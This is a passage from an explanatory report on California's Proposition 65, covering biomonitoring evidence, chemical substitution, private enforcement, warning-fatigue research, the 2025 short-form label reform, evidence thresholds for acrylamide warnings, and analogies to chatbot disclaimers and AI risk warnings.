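Bui found a similar pattern with the TRI, where the clearest improvements came in states that added their own targets. In both cases, much of the disclosure law's effect may have come from helping governments regulate.

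The evidence that Proposition 65 contributed to later laws is stronger than the evidence that those laws would not have passed without it. Legislators worried about lead in children's jewellery, for example, might have acted anyway. Polsky and Schwarzman also describe their article as deliberately "lopsided" because it documents neglected benefits without weighing them against the costs.

### What blood and urine samples show

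Knox and colleagues looked for changes in chemical levels in people's bodies. They used a federal health survey that tests blood and urine from about 5,000 people a year, and compared results from 1999 to 2016 with the dates when California listed the chemicals. Of the 37 chemicals they studied, California listed 11 before the testing began, 11 during it and four afterwards. It had not listed the other 11.

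The 11 chemicals listed during the testing period allowed a before-and-after comparison between Californians and other Americans. In simplified form, the researchers estimated:

ln(concentration) = *a* + *b* × listed + *c* × California + *d* × (listed × California)

"Listed" is 0 before the listing and 1 after, while "California" is 1 for Californians and 0 for everyone else. The change outside California is *b*, and *d* is the extra change among Californians, so their total change is *b* + *d*. The full model also adjusted for age, sex, income, race and ethnicity, and, where relevant, smoking and how diluted a urine sample was.

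The table converts four of the results from the logarithmic scale into approximate percentages. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the extra change in California.

| Chemical | Change outside California | Change in California | Range for the extra change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bisphenol A (BPA), used in some plastics and can linings | −39% | −33% | −7% to +35% |
| DEHP, a phthalate | −33% | −33% | −18% to +22% |
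| Chloroform | −18% | −18% | −39% to +35% |
| Naphthalene, found in fumes and moth repellents | +49% | +65% | −10% to +35% |

Levels of six of the 11 chemicals fell significantly after listing, but the average change in Californians did not differ significantly from the change elsewhere for any of the 11. For BPA, an extra fall of more than about 7% in California is unlikely. The chloroform estimate is so uncertain that a large extra fall remains possible.

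The researchers suggest that Californians and other Americans had similar results because companies reformulated their products nationwide, as managers described in interviews. That could well be true, but the same pattern would appear if Proposition 65 had no effect and something else reduced exposure across the country. If the law changes products nationwide, the rest of the United States can't serve as a comparison group, and the study doesn't include another one.

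Levels also declined for 11 of the 15 chemicals that California had not listed by the end of the testing. This comparison is imperfect too, because federal scientists usually choose to monitor chemicals that already worry people. For example, the EPA had negotiated with companies to phase out two important PFAS, and campaigns had turned many shoppers against parabens, which are preservatives in cosmetics. Still, exposure can fall a long way without a Proposition 65 listing.

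Another problem is that the model compares the average for all the years before a listing with the average for the years after it, so a chemical that was already declining steadily will appear to fall after the listing. The table shows BPA about 39% lower outside California after its 2013 listing, but the national median fell by only 15% between the 2013–14 and 2015–16 survey rounds.

Californians had lower levels of 18 of the 37 chemicals than other Americans, and higher levels of four. But lower levels were about as common for chemicals not listed under Proposition 65 as for listed ones. Direct regulation is the most likely explanation for the lower levels of chemicals in diesel exhaust, since California's diesel emissions fell by 78% between 1990 and 2014 under a series of state rules. Those rules followed the state's listing of diesel exhaust in 1990, so Proposition 65 may have contributed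 indirectly, but the blood and urine tests can't separate its effect from that of direct regulation.

Knox and colleagues make their strongest claim about DEHP, arguing that Proposition 65 very likely reduced exposure to it. After DEHP was listed in 2003, plaintiffs brought many well-publicised cases, and companies settled by agreeing to remove it from their products. This evidence is more convincing than the before-and-after figures alone, because the settlements offer a specific reason why exposure fell.

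### When companies switch to a similar chemical

A company can comply by replacing a listed chemical with a closely related one that isn't listed. Levels of DEHP fell after 2003, while levels of DiNP, another phthalate, rose until about 2012. California listed DiNP in 2013, and its median level then fell by 65% between the last two rounds of testing.

This reversal is some of the better evidence that the list affects exposure. A general decline in toxic chemicals wouldn't explain why DiNP rose for years and then fell sharply soon after its listing. But the study covered only one full round of testing after the listing, and other governments were also restricting phthalates.

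The pattern was similar for BPA. Between 2013–14 and 2015–16, the median level of BPA fell by 15%, while the level of its substitute, BPS, rose by 20%. Proposition 65's penalties did not apply to BPS until the end of 2024. A year later, JD Supra's *Prop 65 Roundup* (2026) reported that the state's experts had found that BPS was clearly shown to cause developmental harm.

A fall in BPA therefore overstates the health benefit if people absorb more BPS instead. OEHHA is considering whether to list a class of bisphenols, which would make this kind of switch less attractive. Knox and colleagues also recommend requiring companies to replace any listed chemical they remove with a safer alternative. The law requires a warning about the original chemical but sets no standard for its replacement.

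### How independent is the research?

The three main studies come from one small group. Polsky and Schwarzman worked on all of them, and Silent Spring Institute researchers co-wrote two. The same state research grant supported all three. Polsky had earlier litigated Proposition 65 cases for California.

Silent Spring Institute's *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S* (2024) discloses that the study of blood and urine was also funded by payments that private plaintiffs in Proposition 65 cases directed to the institute instead of civil penalties. The institute therefore has some interest in the law's reputation. This doesn't make the study's findings wrong, and its results offer little support for a distinct effect in California. Confirmation by researchers without these connections would still be valuable.

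Publicity about the paper was much less careful than the paper. In its announcement, the institute said the law had worked. The Los Angeles Times credited the labels in a 2024 headline, *California’s warning labels about chemicals have actually cut the toxins*. OEHHA describes the research as confirming that the law encourages reformulation, which is closer to the evidence. Knox and colleagues conclude that in most cases the effect of a listing is too weak for current national testing to detect.

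### Does the law mainly enrich lawyers?

CalChamber argues that "bounty hunters" use the law to extract settlements from businesses, which then pass the cost on to consumers. Polsky and Schwarzman defend the law but concede that money often seems to be the main motive when lawyers who know little about toxic chemicals pursue violations that hardly affect health.

Official accounts show that much of the money does go to lawyers. The California Attorney General's *Proposition 65 Executive Summary 2019 Private Settlements* lists 43 settlements, worth $793,000 in total, for one individual represented by the firm Brodsky & Smith. Legal fees and costs made up $724,250 of that, or 91%. If the usual split applied to the remaining $68,750 in penalties, OEHHA received about $51,600 and the plaintiff about $17,200, or about $400 per settlement. In cases like these, legal fees are a much stronger incentive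 to sue than the plaintiff's share of the penalty.

The average payment in those 43 settlements was about $18,400. A company could easily spend more than that on experts to prove its product was safe, so even an innocent company might settle.

Other plaintiffs' settlements divided the money very differently. The company APS&EE reached 22 settlements in which only 32% of the money went on fees and costs. The campaign group As You Sow had a single settlement of $350,000, with 93% for fees and costs. The division of the money is therefore a poor guide to a plaintiff's motives. It also doesn't show whether a settlement reduced exposure, since large fees or a large penalty could come from a case that removed lead from a toy or from one that only added a sign.

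After private plaintiffs sent notices about several seafood products, the Attorney General investigated the distributor PAFCO. Insurance Journal's *California Seafood Distributor Paying $248K for Prop 65 Violations* (2026) reports that the company must pay $248,000 and take steps to minimise the lead and cadmium introduced during processing. Other seafood sellers can seek to join the settlement on similar terms, which could reduce exposure across much of the industry.

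Downey Brand's *A Year in Review* counted 676 notices in 2023 about missing warnings for unleaded gasoline at service stations. About eight individuals led this campaign, and two law firms represented most of them. Service stations can post a warning but can't reformulate gasoline, and most drivers already know it is dangerous to swallow or inhale.

Some claims also fail on legal grounds after companies have spent heavily responding to them. Enforcers filed more than 100 lawsuits in 2025 over DEA, an ingredient in some cosmetics. In June 2026 the Attorney General conceded that requiring cancer warnings for it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

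Private enforcement seems to produce both real changes and considerable waste, but nobody has measured how much of each. Companies told Ohayon and her colleagues that they reformulated products to avoid warnings and lawsuits. Private plaintiffs bring most of the cases, and without them many businesses could probably ignore the duty to warn. CalChamber, which represents businesses in general, says the cost of lawsuits falls hardest on small ones. The interviews with major manufacturers and retailers did not cover small businesses.

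A narrower reform could keep the threat of a lawsuit while discouraging weak claims. A 2024 bill, which never got out of committee, would have required plaintiffs to give the accused business the facts behind their certificate of merit. Before deciding whether to settle, the business could then have checked whether the plaintiff had tested the right product and assumed a plausible level of use.

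## Do people stop heeding warnings when there are too many?

Proposition 65 warnings are so common in California that critics think people no longer notice them, a problem known as warning fatigue. The evidence partly supports this. People pay less attention to a warning they have already seen several times, and some stop obeying it within weeks. But researchers disagree about whether false alarms make people complacent, and in the largest study of browser warnings, most users turned back from sites flagged as dangerous.

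Warning fatigue covers several effects with different causes and remedies:

- **Habituation:** people respond less to a message because they have seen it before.
- **False-alarm effect:** people stop believing a warning because the harm it predicted didn't come.
- **Dilution:** people overlook serious warnings because trivial ones surround them.
- **Lack of gradation:** people can't tell a large danger from a small one because the warnings look alike.

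### Seeing the same warning again

People get used to warnings quickly. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on computer warnings, describes a study in which the time people spent attending to a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Some of that drop is harmless, because people don't need 15 seconds to reread a message they remember.

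Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) tested whether the brain habituates to repeated security warnings in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*. They scanned the brains of 22 young adults who viewed 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screenshots, six times each in random order. Some brain regions responded more strongly to the warnings, but in those regions the response to both kinds of image faded about equally with repetition. Participants only had to say whether each image was familiar, so the study can't show whether they would have obeyed the warnings.

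A three-week field experiment directly measured whether people obeyed warnings. Researchers had 102 university students download and rank apps from an app store built for the study. Each app displayed the permissions it requested, and the students were told to reject any app that requested one of four, such as permission to charge their credit card or delete their photos. A quiz checked that they knew the rule. At the start, they rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students who always saw the same warning design rejected only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%. Students also regained some of their caution after a day's break.

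Nothing bad happened to students who installed the risky apps, so some may have decided that the warnings were empty. That can't be the whole explanation, because changing the design helped even though it didn't change the consequences.

Habituation may also spread from one warning to another. *When information security depends on font size* cites research suggesting that people can tune out a warning they have never seen if it looks like a familiar one.

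The best evidence against general warning fatigue comes from ordinary web browsing. *Alice in Warningland*, by Akhawe and Felt, recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They also continued past a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm that a connection is secure.

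Chrome's SSL warnings did much worse. WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013) reports that users clicked through 70.2% of them. The researchers thought Chrome's users were either ignoring valid warnings or tired of invalid ones. But Firefox users heeded most warnings about the same kind of problem, so weariness with warnings in general can't easily explain the gap. The warning's design and frequency probably matter too.

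A browser warning also interrupts the user and requires a decision. A Proposition 65 sign on a garage wall does neither, so the browser results probably overstate how many people would heed the sign.

### When the predicted harm doesn't come

A false alarm isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*. Taking it makes sense when the probability of harm, *p*, satisfies:

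*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

If salting a town's roads costs $1,000 and ice would cause $4,000 of damage, the town should salt whenever the chance of ice exceeds 25%. Warnings issued at exactly 25% would be false three times out of four. About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Because lives are at stake, people should heed these warnings even if the chance of a tornado is much lower than 25%, but they may not if false alarms are so common.

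LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested this in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* by asking participants to decide whether to salt roads, given a forecast of the overnight low and advice from a decision aid. The study had 354 participants, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

*How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (Insurance Journal, 2015) describes an experiment in which people received advice on whether to salt roads. In one version, 29 of the 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms, and in another, 38 of 56 were. The extra false alarms made people moderately less likely to follow the advice.

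The proportion of false alarms rose only from 64% to 68%, while the number of recommendations rose by almost a quarter, so the result may reflect the number of warnings as well as their accuracy. Reducing false alarms below the usual level didn't significantly improve compliance.

Studies of real tornado warnings conflict. *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and compared their answers with local records. In the average respondent's county, nearly 90% of tornado warnings had been false alarms, and about 30% of respondents lived where every warning had been false. Neither the proportion of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Respondents also believed the warnings were more accurate than they were.

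Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, questioned people within a month of a severe storm. They too found that people's impressions of how often false alarms happened were unrelated to the actual local rate. Yet the actual rate did predict how people responded to warnings. False alarms seem unlikely to influence people who haven't noticed how common they are, so places with many false alarms may differ in some other way that affects how people respond.

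The most worrying result comes from the economists Simmons and Sutter, who found, according to Trainor and colleagues, that a high false-alarm ratio in a region increased the likelihood of tornado deaths and injuries by 29–40%. But Simmons and Sutter inferred people's behaviour from the casualties and did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning.

Experts summarise this literature differently. Trainor and colleagues write that much of it suggests no cry-wolf effect, while Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who has studied the effect, says in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that a lot of research hints at one. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) is also more pessimistic, but says warning agencies can reduce scepticism by being transparent. The National Weather Service has no regular way of telling the public that a tornado warning was false, or why.

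People get much less feedback on cancer warnings than on tornado warnings. They usually learn within an hour whether a tornado siren was a false alarm. But a shopper who buys a kettle with a cancer warning and stays healthy hasn't learned that the warning was false, because a carcinogen can exceed California's threshold and still harm very few of the people exposed, and any illness could take decades to appear. Shoppers may lose faith in the warnings anyway, but the weather studies can't show whether they do.

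### Serious warnings among trivial ones

Accurate warnings about tiny risks can make people less likely to notice warnings about large ones. OEHHA's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2023) argues that needless warnings in California are diluting the necessary ones. It quotes a shop worker who wrote that customers are either numb to the labels or want to know more and can't find out.

That is an anecdote, and OEHHA didn't test the claim. An experiment could isolate dilution by keeping the number of serious warnings the same and varying the number of trivial ones. In the app store experiment, about 63% of the warnings listed only harmless permissions, such as setting an alarm. Students had to pick out the dangerous requests from the rest, much as shoppers do in California. But the researchers didn't vary that proportion, so they couldn't tell how much the harmless warnings contributed to the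 decline.

Some Californians still notice the warnings. The state's Proposition 65 website had about 420,000 visitors a month in early 2023, down from 475,000 in 2021. Some of those visitors were probably businesses, and the figure doesn't show how many people saw a warning and ignored it.

### Telling a large danger from a small one

In *Efficient Warnings, Not "Wolf or Puppy" Warnings* (2016), Lisa Robinson, Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser mainly criticise current warnings, including those under Proposition 65, for giving consumers little help in telling serious risks ("wolves") from trivial ones ("puppies"). Since trivial risks are far more common, people learn to ignore the warnings and are then unprepared for a serious risk. The economists want warnings to reflect the size of the risk, so that people make roughly the choices they would make if they were well informed.

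Warnings that don't distinguish large risks from small ones can cause harm even when people still pay attention to them. A shopper who reads every label might give up a food with a trace of lead but keep using a far more dangerous product that carries the same warning.

Experimental evidence suggests that people can use information about the degree of danger. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate* compared ways of presenting forecasts in a game where players decided whether to pay for a precaution. Giving players the probability of harm persuaded more of them to take precautions than only telling them what to do. Instructions alone implied false certainty, which made them more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Forecasts that included both a probability and a recommendation had most of the benefits of each.

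The players also had to see the actual probabilities. A general explanation of how risk figures had informed the advice was a poor substitute. This suggests that a Proposition 65 label might work better if it gave the size of the risk than if it explained that the state had assessed it. But while forecasters can check their probabilities against the next day's weather, the estimated risk from a small dose of a carcinogen is usually extrapolated from animal studies. A precise number on a label could suggest more certainty than the science supports.

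### The case against mandatory disclosure

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider reject mandatory disclosure altogether in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that it rarely helps ordinary people make complex, unfamiliar decisions. It works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and people notice, understand and use it. People usually have neither the time nor the inclination to do so.

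People face so many disclosures that making each one shorter and clearer doesn't solve this problem. A shopper could read one well-designed warning in ten seconds, but nobody will do that for each of the hundreds of warnings, privacy notices and contracts they encounter. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also think legislators like disclosure because it costs the government little and provokes little opposition. Disclosure can therefore take the place of regulation that would work better.

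One reply is that a warning can change what companies sell even if consumers ignore it, as Ohayon's interviews with managers suggest. Proposition 65 can also influence what companies buy. According to Silent Spring Institute, some large health care institutions encourage their suppliers to use certifiers such as Green Seal, which bars chemicals on the Proposition 65 list from the cleaning products it approves. A hospital can then avoid those chemicals even if its staff never read a label.

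This reply answers much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument, which is mainly about consumers. But companies reformulate products because they expect a cancer warning to drive customers away. If every competing product carries the same vague warning, no company looks worse than its competitors, and a manufacturer has less reason to pay for a safer ingredient. Over-labeling could therefore weaken the law's effect on producers as well as consumers.

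### Why companies warn when they don't have to

OEHHA created the short-form warning in 2016 at the request of businesses, which had complained that the full text wouldn't fit on small packages. The full warning named at least one chemical and was 26 to 44 words long. The short form needed only a phrase such as "WARNING: Cancer" and the address of the state's website.

Companies soon put the short-form warning on washing machines, refrigerators and stoves. Kaplan and Tirre (2025) write in *Act Now! New California Proposition 65 Warnings Requirements Are Here* that most of their law firm's clients chose it. Websites and catalogues had to carry the same warning as the product, which made a short warning that named no chemical more attractive.

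OEHHA found strong signs that many companies were using the warning as a precaution. Between January 2019 and March 2023, it sent letters to 40 businesses, 33 of which used the short-form warning, asking what exposure they were warning about. Most didn't identify an exposure likely to need a warning. Some products contained a listed chemical only in a part customers couldn't touch, such as a motor. One customer reported that a pet bed company had told them that nothing in the bed could cause cancer, but that it had to put the warning on everything.

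The company was wrong about the law, but its choice may have made financial sense. OEHHA estimated that changing short-form labels would cost an average of $4,273 per business. The average Proposition 65 settlement in 2024 was about $78,000. If a warning removes the threat of a claim and doesn't reduce sales, a company saves money by adding one whenever the chance of a claim exceeds:

$4,273 ÷ $78,000 = 5.5%

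That is the chance of having to settle, which may have little to do with whether the product is dangerous. If the company hasn't printed its packaging yet, adding a few words might cost only $100. The warning would then be worth adding if the chance of a claim were above about 0.13%, or one in 780.

The chance of facing a claim varies by industry. National Law Review counts 5,398 notices of violation in 2024, filed by only about 40 private enforcers. Bureau Veritas reports that food and dietary supplements accounted for 53% of settlements and judgments in the second quarter of 2026. A supplement company therefore faces a higher risk than a washing machine manufacturer, but even a small risk of a claim can justify a very cheap warning.

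Lost sales can change the calculation. In the table, a kettle manufacturer has a 10% chance of a claim if it doesn't warn. The label cost comes from OEHHA and the settlement is the average, but the chance of a claim, the lost profits and the cost of identifying a chemical are assumptions.

| Cost | No warning | Old short form | Short form naming a chemical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New label | $0 | $4,273 | $4,273 |
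| Identifying the chemical | $0 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Lost profits | $0 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected cost of a claim | $7,800 | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$7,800** | **$5,273** | **$9,273** |

With these numbers, the old short-form warning is the cheapest choice even if the kettle exposes nobody to anything. If the company has to name a chemical, going without a warning is cheaper. The company's calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else, since each needless warning may make shoppers a little less likely to notice the next one.

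### What California changed

OEHHA first tried to fix the short form in 2021. Its proposal would have restricted the warning to small labels, but businesses said measuring every label was impractical, and the proposal lapsed in 2022. The rules that took effect on January 1, 2025, let companies use the short form on a package of any size but require them to name at least one chemical. For example, a warning that used to read "Reproductive Harm" can now read "Risk of reproductive harm from exposure to Bisphenol A."

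Industry groups objected that a longer warning would crowd out other information and might require larger packaging. OEHHA replied in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2024) that the new text would usually be 8 to 14 words long, compared with 2 to 5 for the old text, but agreed to extend the transition from two years to three. Products made before January 1, 2028, can keep the old wording, and shops can sell them until they run out. Warnings that name no chemical may therefore remain on shelves well after the deadline.

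OEHHA expects fewer needless warnings because a company that has to name a chemical may discover that it doesn't need to warn. This prediction is plausible, but a company could still name a chemical it suspects is present without measuring anyone's exposure. Companies also still face financial pressure to warn. Seyfarth's *California Proposition 65* (2025) puts in-court settlements at more than $76 million in 2024, about five times OEHHA's estimate of the total one-time cost of changing the short-form labels.

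The reform should help people who want to look up a chemical. In a 2015 survey for OEHHA, 66% of respondents thought a warning with chemical names was more helpful than one without. But the survey measured what people preferred, and they can't judge how large the risk is from a name alone.

### Disclaimers on chatbots

OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude have long displayed a short line near the text box saying that the model can make mistakes. This warning has most of the features that make people ignore warnings. Its wording and position stay the same, and it appears whether someone asks for a birthday poem or the right dose of a drug. Unlike a browser warning, it doesn't interrupt the user. Since other chatbots use similar wording, people who learn to ignore the warning on one may ignore it on others.

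People can easily tell when a tornado warning was a false alarm, but they can't as easily tell whether a chatbot disclaimer was warranted, because a false answer can look just like a correct one. Users who never check the answers may conclude that the disclaimer is unnecessary even while they are believing false ones. As models become more accurate, users will also catch fewer errors, so they may stop checking just as they begin to use the models for more important decisions.

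More specific warnings seem to work better, at least at first. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person expressions of doubt, participants agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers themselves. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. The experiment didn't test whether people would still notice these phrases after seeing them every day for a month.

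That warning also depends on the model expressing doubt about the answers that are most likely to be wrong. A model that hedged every answer would recreate the short-form problem, and one that hedged only its correct answers would make users worse off.

Developers appear to have moved away from specific warnings in medicine. In *A systematic analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found that the share of language model outputs with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% to just under 1% across models released between 2022 and 2025. Some of the lost disclaimers may have been unnecessary, but at 1%, very few can remain even on answers to dangerous questions.

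The kettle calculation suggests a possible reason. A permanent general disclaimer under the text box costs almost nothing, probably loses few customers and may help the company's defence if someone sues. A specific warning inside an answer makes the product more irritating to use. A developer that considered only its own interests would keep the disclaimer and remove the specific warnings, even if those warnings protected people better. But the study doesn't reveal the developers' motives, and they may have just trained their models to answer more directly.

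### Warnings that AI could be catastrophic

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement drew attention to the danger, but as a hazard warning it was limited in the same way as a label that says only "Cancer", because it didn't mention any particular model, give a probability or tell the public what to do.

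A warning about one AI risk can raise concern about that risk without reducing concern about others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias.

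The experiments measured people's reactions soon after they read a few headlines. They can't show what happens when people hear the same warning for years and no catastrophe follows. People may come to treat the warning as a false alarm, although a few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the danger was never real.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI poses no catastrophic risk and that it carries a 2% chance of catastrophe each year. If the risk is real, the chance of getting through five years safely is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. After five safe years, the probability that the risk is real should therefore fall only slightly, from 50% to:

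0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 1) = 47%

The public may not reason this way, and weather research offers only limited guidance on how people will react to AI warnings. A tornado warning covers a particular place for a short time and tells people to take shelter. After a general warning about AI, most people can do little except support or oppose a policy, so researchers can't measure its success by counting how many people took shelter. A warning about a particular model and a tested capability would give people more to act on. Whoever issued it could also withdraw it, and explain why, if later tests showed that the danger was smaller than first thought.

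## How much evidence should trigger a mandatory warning?

A warning law has to set a threshold for how much evidence, and what kind, makes a warning mandatory. If the threshold is low, people get many warnings about things that turn out to be harmless, but a high one may leave them living with a real danger for years before a company has to warn them.

The chemical laws set quite different thresholds, and courts have since blocked several warnings because scientists disagreed about the danger. No single threshold suits every kind of disclosure. An unnecessary entry in a public database does little harm, so an entry can reasonably require less evidence than a cancer warning on food. For frontier AI, the main difficulty is that estimates of the probability of a disaster can differ so widely that the same sensible rule would require a warning under some estimates and not under others.

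### What the chemical laws require

Under OSHA's original hazard communication rule, a single positive, statistically significant study was enough to establish a health hazard if the researchers had followed accepted scientific principles, according to OSHA's comparison of the old and new texts. The main exception was test-tube studies, which generally weren't enough on their own (OSHA, 1994).

A one-study rule is good at catching dangers, but it also produces false alarms about chemicals that many people study. Suppose a chemical is harmless and each study has a 5% chance of wrongly finding harm. After 20 studies, the chance of at least one false positive is:

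1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Nineteen negative studies would not have cancelled the positive one.

Manufacturers also had to identify a chemical as a carcinogen or potential carcinogen if the National Toxicology Program (NTP), a federal research programme, or the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, had done so.

OSHA dropped both rules in 2012. Manufacturers must now weigh positive and negative results together, along with the quality of the studies and how the chemical acts in the body. A single good study may still justify classification, but neither one study nor an NTP or IARC listing automatically requires it. ISHN's *OSHA's overlooked gift to the chemical industry* objects that companies can now dispute a listing using their own reading of the evidence. Its example is acrylonitrile, an ingredient of plastics and rubber whose cancer classification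 the industry disputes. The objection has some force, because the BlueGreen Alliance found many data sheets that left out well-established cancer hazards.

Under EPCRA, the EPA may add a chemical to the release inventory if it finds sufficient evidence that the chemical "is known to cause or can reasonably be anticipated to cause" serious harm to people or the environment. For short-term illness, the EPA must consider the concentrations likely to occur beyond the factory's fence, which makes the test partly about risk. The statute has no such requirement for cancer and other long-term effects.

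The EPA can use an outside body's work without being bound by it. In 2010 it added 16 chemicals that the NTP had classified as "reasonably anticipated" to cause cancer in people, after determining for itself that they met the statutory test. It can also turn down an outside body's request. In 2014 the Toxics Use Reduction Institute, in Massachusetts, asked the EPA to list 25 chemicals. The EPA's *Toxics Use Reduction Institute (TURI) Petition to Add 25 Chemicals* records that the agency added 12 of them in November 2022, more than eight years later. It rejected nine others because the data were insufficient. Those nine aren't necessarily safe. A chemical that nobody has studied can't meet the threshold, and EPCRA doesn't require its manufacturer to study it.

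Proposition 65 has the most automatic process. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2025) lists three ways for a chemical to qualify as a carcinogen:

- the state's own experts conclude that valid testing has clearly shown it to cause cancer;
- a body those experts consider authoritative formally identifies it as a cause of cancer;
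- a state or federal agency formally requires a label identifying it as one.

California recognises five authoritative bodies, and a finding from any one of them is enough to list a chemical: IARC, the NTP, the EPA, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. California at first listed only chemicals with evidence from human studies, but a court later ruled that it must also list chemicals known to cause cancer only in animals.

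| Regime | Evidence required | Who decides | Effect of an IARC cancer finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSHA before 2012 | One valid positive study | Manufacturer | Binding |
| OSHA since 2012 | The weight of all the evidence | Manufacturer | Evidence to consider |
| EPCRA | "Known" or "reasonably anticipated" harm | EPA | Evidence to consider |
| Proposition 65 | A finding by state experts or another recognised body | OEHHA | Enough for listing |

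IARC's scientists assess hazard, meaning whether a chemical can cause cancer under some circumstances, using studies of people, studies of animals and research on how the chemical acts in cells. They don't estimate how many people will get cancer at the doses they encounter, which is the risk. A weak carcinogen with excellent evidence can therefore rank above a potent one with patchy evidence. Proposition 65's safe harbor levels are supposed to supply the missing information about risk, but many disputes have started from the gap between hazard and risk.

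### Acrylamide in coffee and other food

When California listed acrylamide in 1990, people knew it as an industrial chemical used in plastics and grout. IARC and the EPA had both classified it as a carcinogen, mainly because of animal studies. In 2002, researchers discovered that acrylamide also forms when people fry, roast or bake potatoes, grain products and coffee beans, so the listing now applied to common foods as well.

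The animal evidence is strong. Mice and rats that swallow acrylamide in food or water develop tumours. In 1994 IARC rated this evidence "sufficient". In OSHA's guidance on carcinogens, that rating generally means that tumours increased in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. But the animals received far higher doses than people get from food, and experts disagree about how well the results apply to people. Andrew Maier, a toxicologist retained by CalChamber, argued that people detoxify acrylamide more readily than rodents do. The food industry had helped fund his research on the subject, but the National Cancer Institute also says that people and rodents absorb and process acrylamide differently. Gina Solomon, a doctor retained by the state, replied that they process it in similar ways.

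IARC rated the human evidence that acrylamide causes cancer as "inadequate" in 1994, and that evidence has remained disputed. Loren Lipworth, an epidemiologist for CalChamber, reviewed 62 studies and found none showing that acrylamide in food raises the risk of cancer. Kurt Straif, who used to run IARC's classification programme and testified for the state, pointed to recent studies that linked acrylamide to ovarian, breast and endometrial cancer.

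Solomon argued that studies finding no link prove little, because cancer can take decades to appear and people's diets vary. OSHA took a similar view in its separate policy on regulating workplace carcinogens. Its *Criteria for consideration of arguments on certain issues* allows a human study that found no link to count only if the workers were exposed for at least 20 years and researchers observed them for at least 30.

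Even a very large study could miss a risk of the size that Proposition 65 covers. OEHHA's safe harbor level for acrylamide is 0.2 micrograms a day, the dose calculated to cause one extra cancer among 100,000 people. If that calculation is right, 100 times that dose, consumed daily for life, would cause 100 extra cancers in a group of 100,000. If 40% of people get cancer anyway, the group would have about 40,000 cases without acrylamide, and chance alone would typically make that number differ by about 220 from the number in an identical unexposed group. The study could not reliably distinguish the 100 extra cases from this chance variation. A study of one rare cancer could detect a smaller increase, but for many small risks, scientists may only ever have animal and laboratory evidence.

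IARC, the EPA and the NTP all consider acrylamide a probable or likely human carcinogen, while the FDA wrote in 2024 that it was "not clear exactly what risk acrylamide poses to humans." These positions don't necessarily conflict, since the three classifications are about hazard (whether acrylamide can cause cancer) and the FDA was writing about risk at the doses in food.

Soon after the discovery, OEHHA recognised that warnings might put people off foods they need for a balanced diet and contribute to warning fatigue. It considered exempting chemicals that form during cooking but never adopted a general exemption. A proposed cancer warning for coffee drew widespread ridicule, as Polsky and Schwarzman recall, and OEHHA exempted coffee in 2019, but other foods remained subject to the law. From late 2019, when CalChamber sued to stop the warnings, enforcers sent 686 notices about acrylamide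 and filed 92 lawsuits.

California tried to fix the warning by making it more exact. The first version said the state knew acrylamide to cause cancer. The second called it a "probable human carcinogen", and the third quoted IARC, the EPA or the NTP by name. On May 2, 2025, the court permanently barred the state from requiring any of them, holding that they violated businesses' free speech rights. The judge accepted that each sentence of the third version might be true, but thought shoppers would conclude that the food raised their own risk of cancer, a question scientists had not settled.

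Animal evidence can therefore still put a chemical on the list, but it may not be enough to force a warning when respected health bodies doubt the risk to people. Steptoe, a law firm critical of Proposition 65, describes a similar 2025 ruling about titanium dioxide in cosmetics and correctly concludes that a chemical that causes cancer in animals won't necessarily do so in people. But neither court found that the chemicals were safe. If a mandatory warning requires scientific consensus about human risk, it may never be lawful for a real risk that is too small for human studies to detect.

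### Glyphosate

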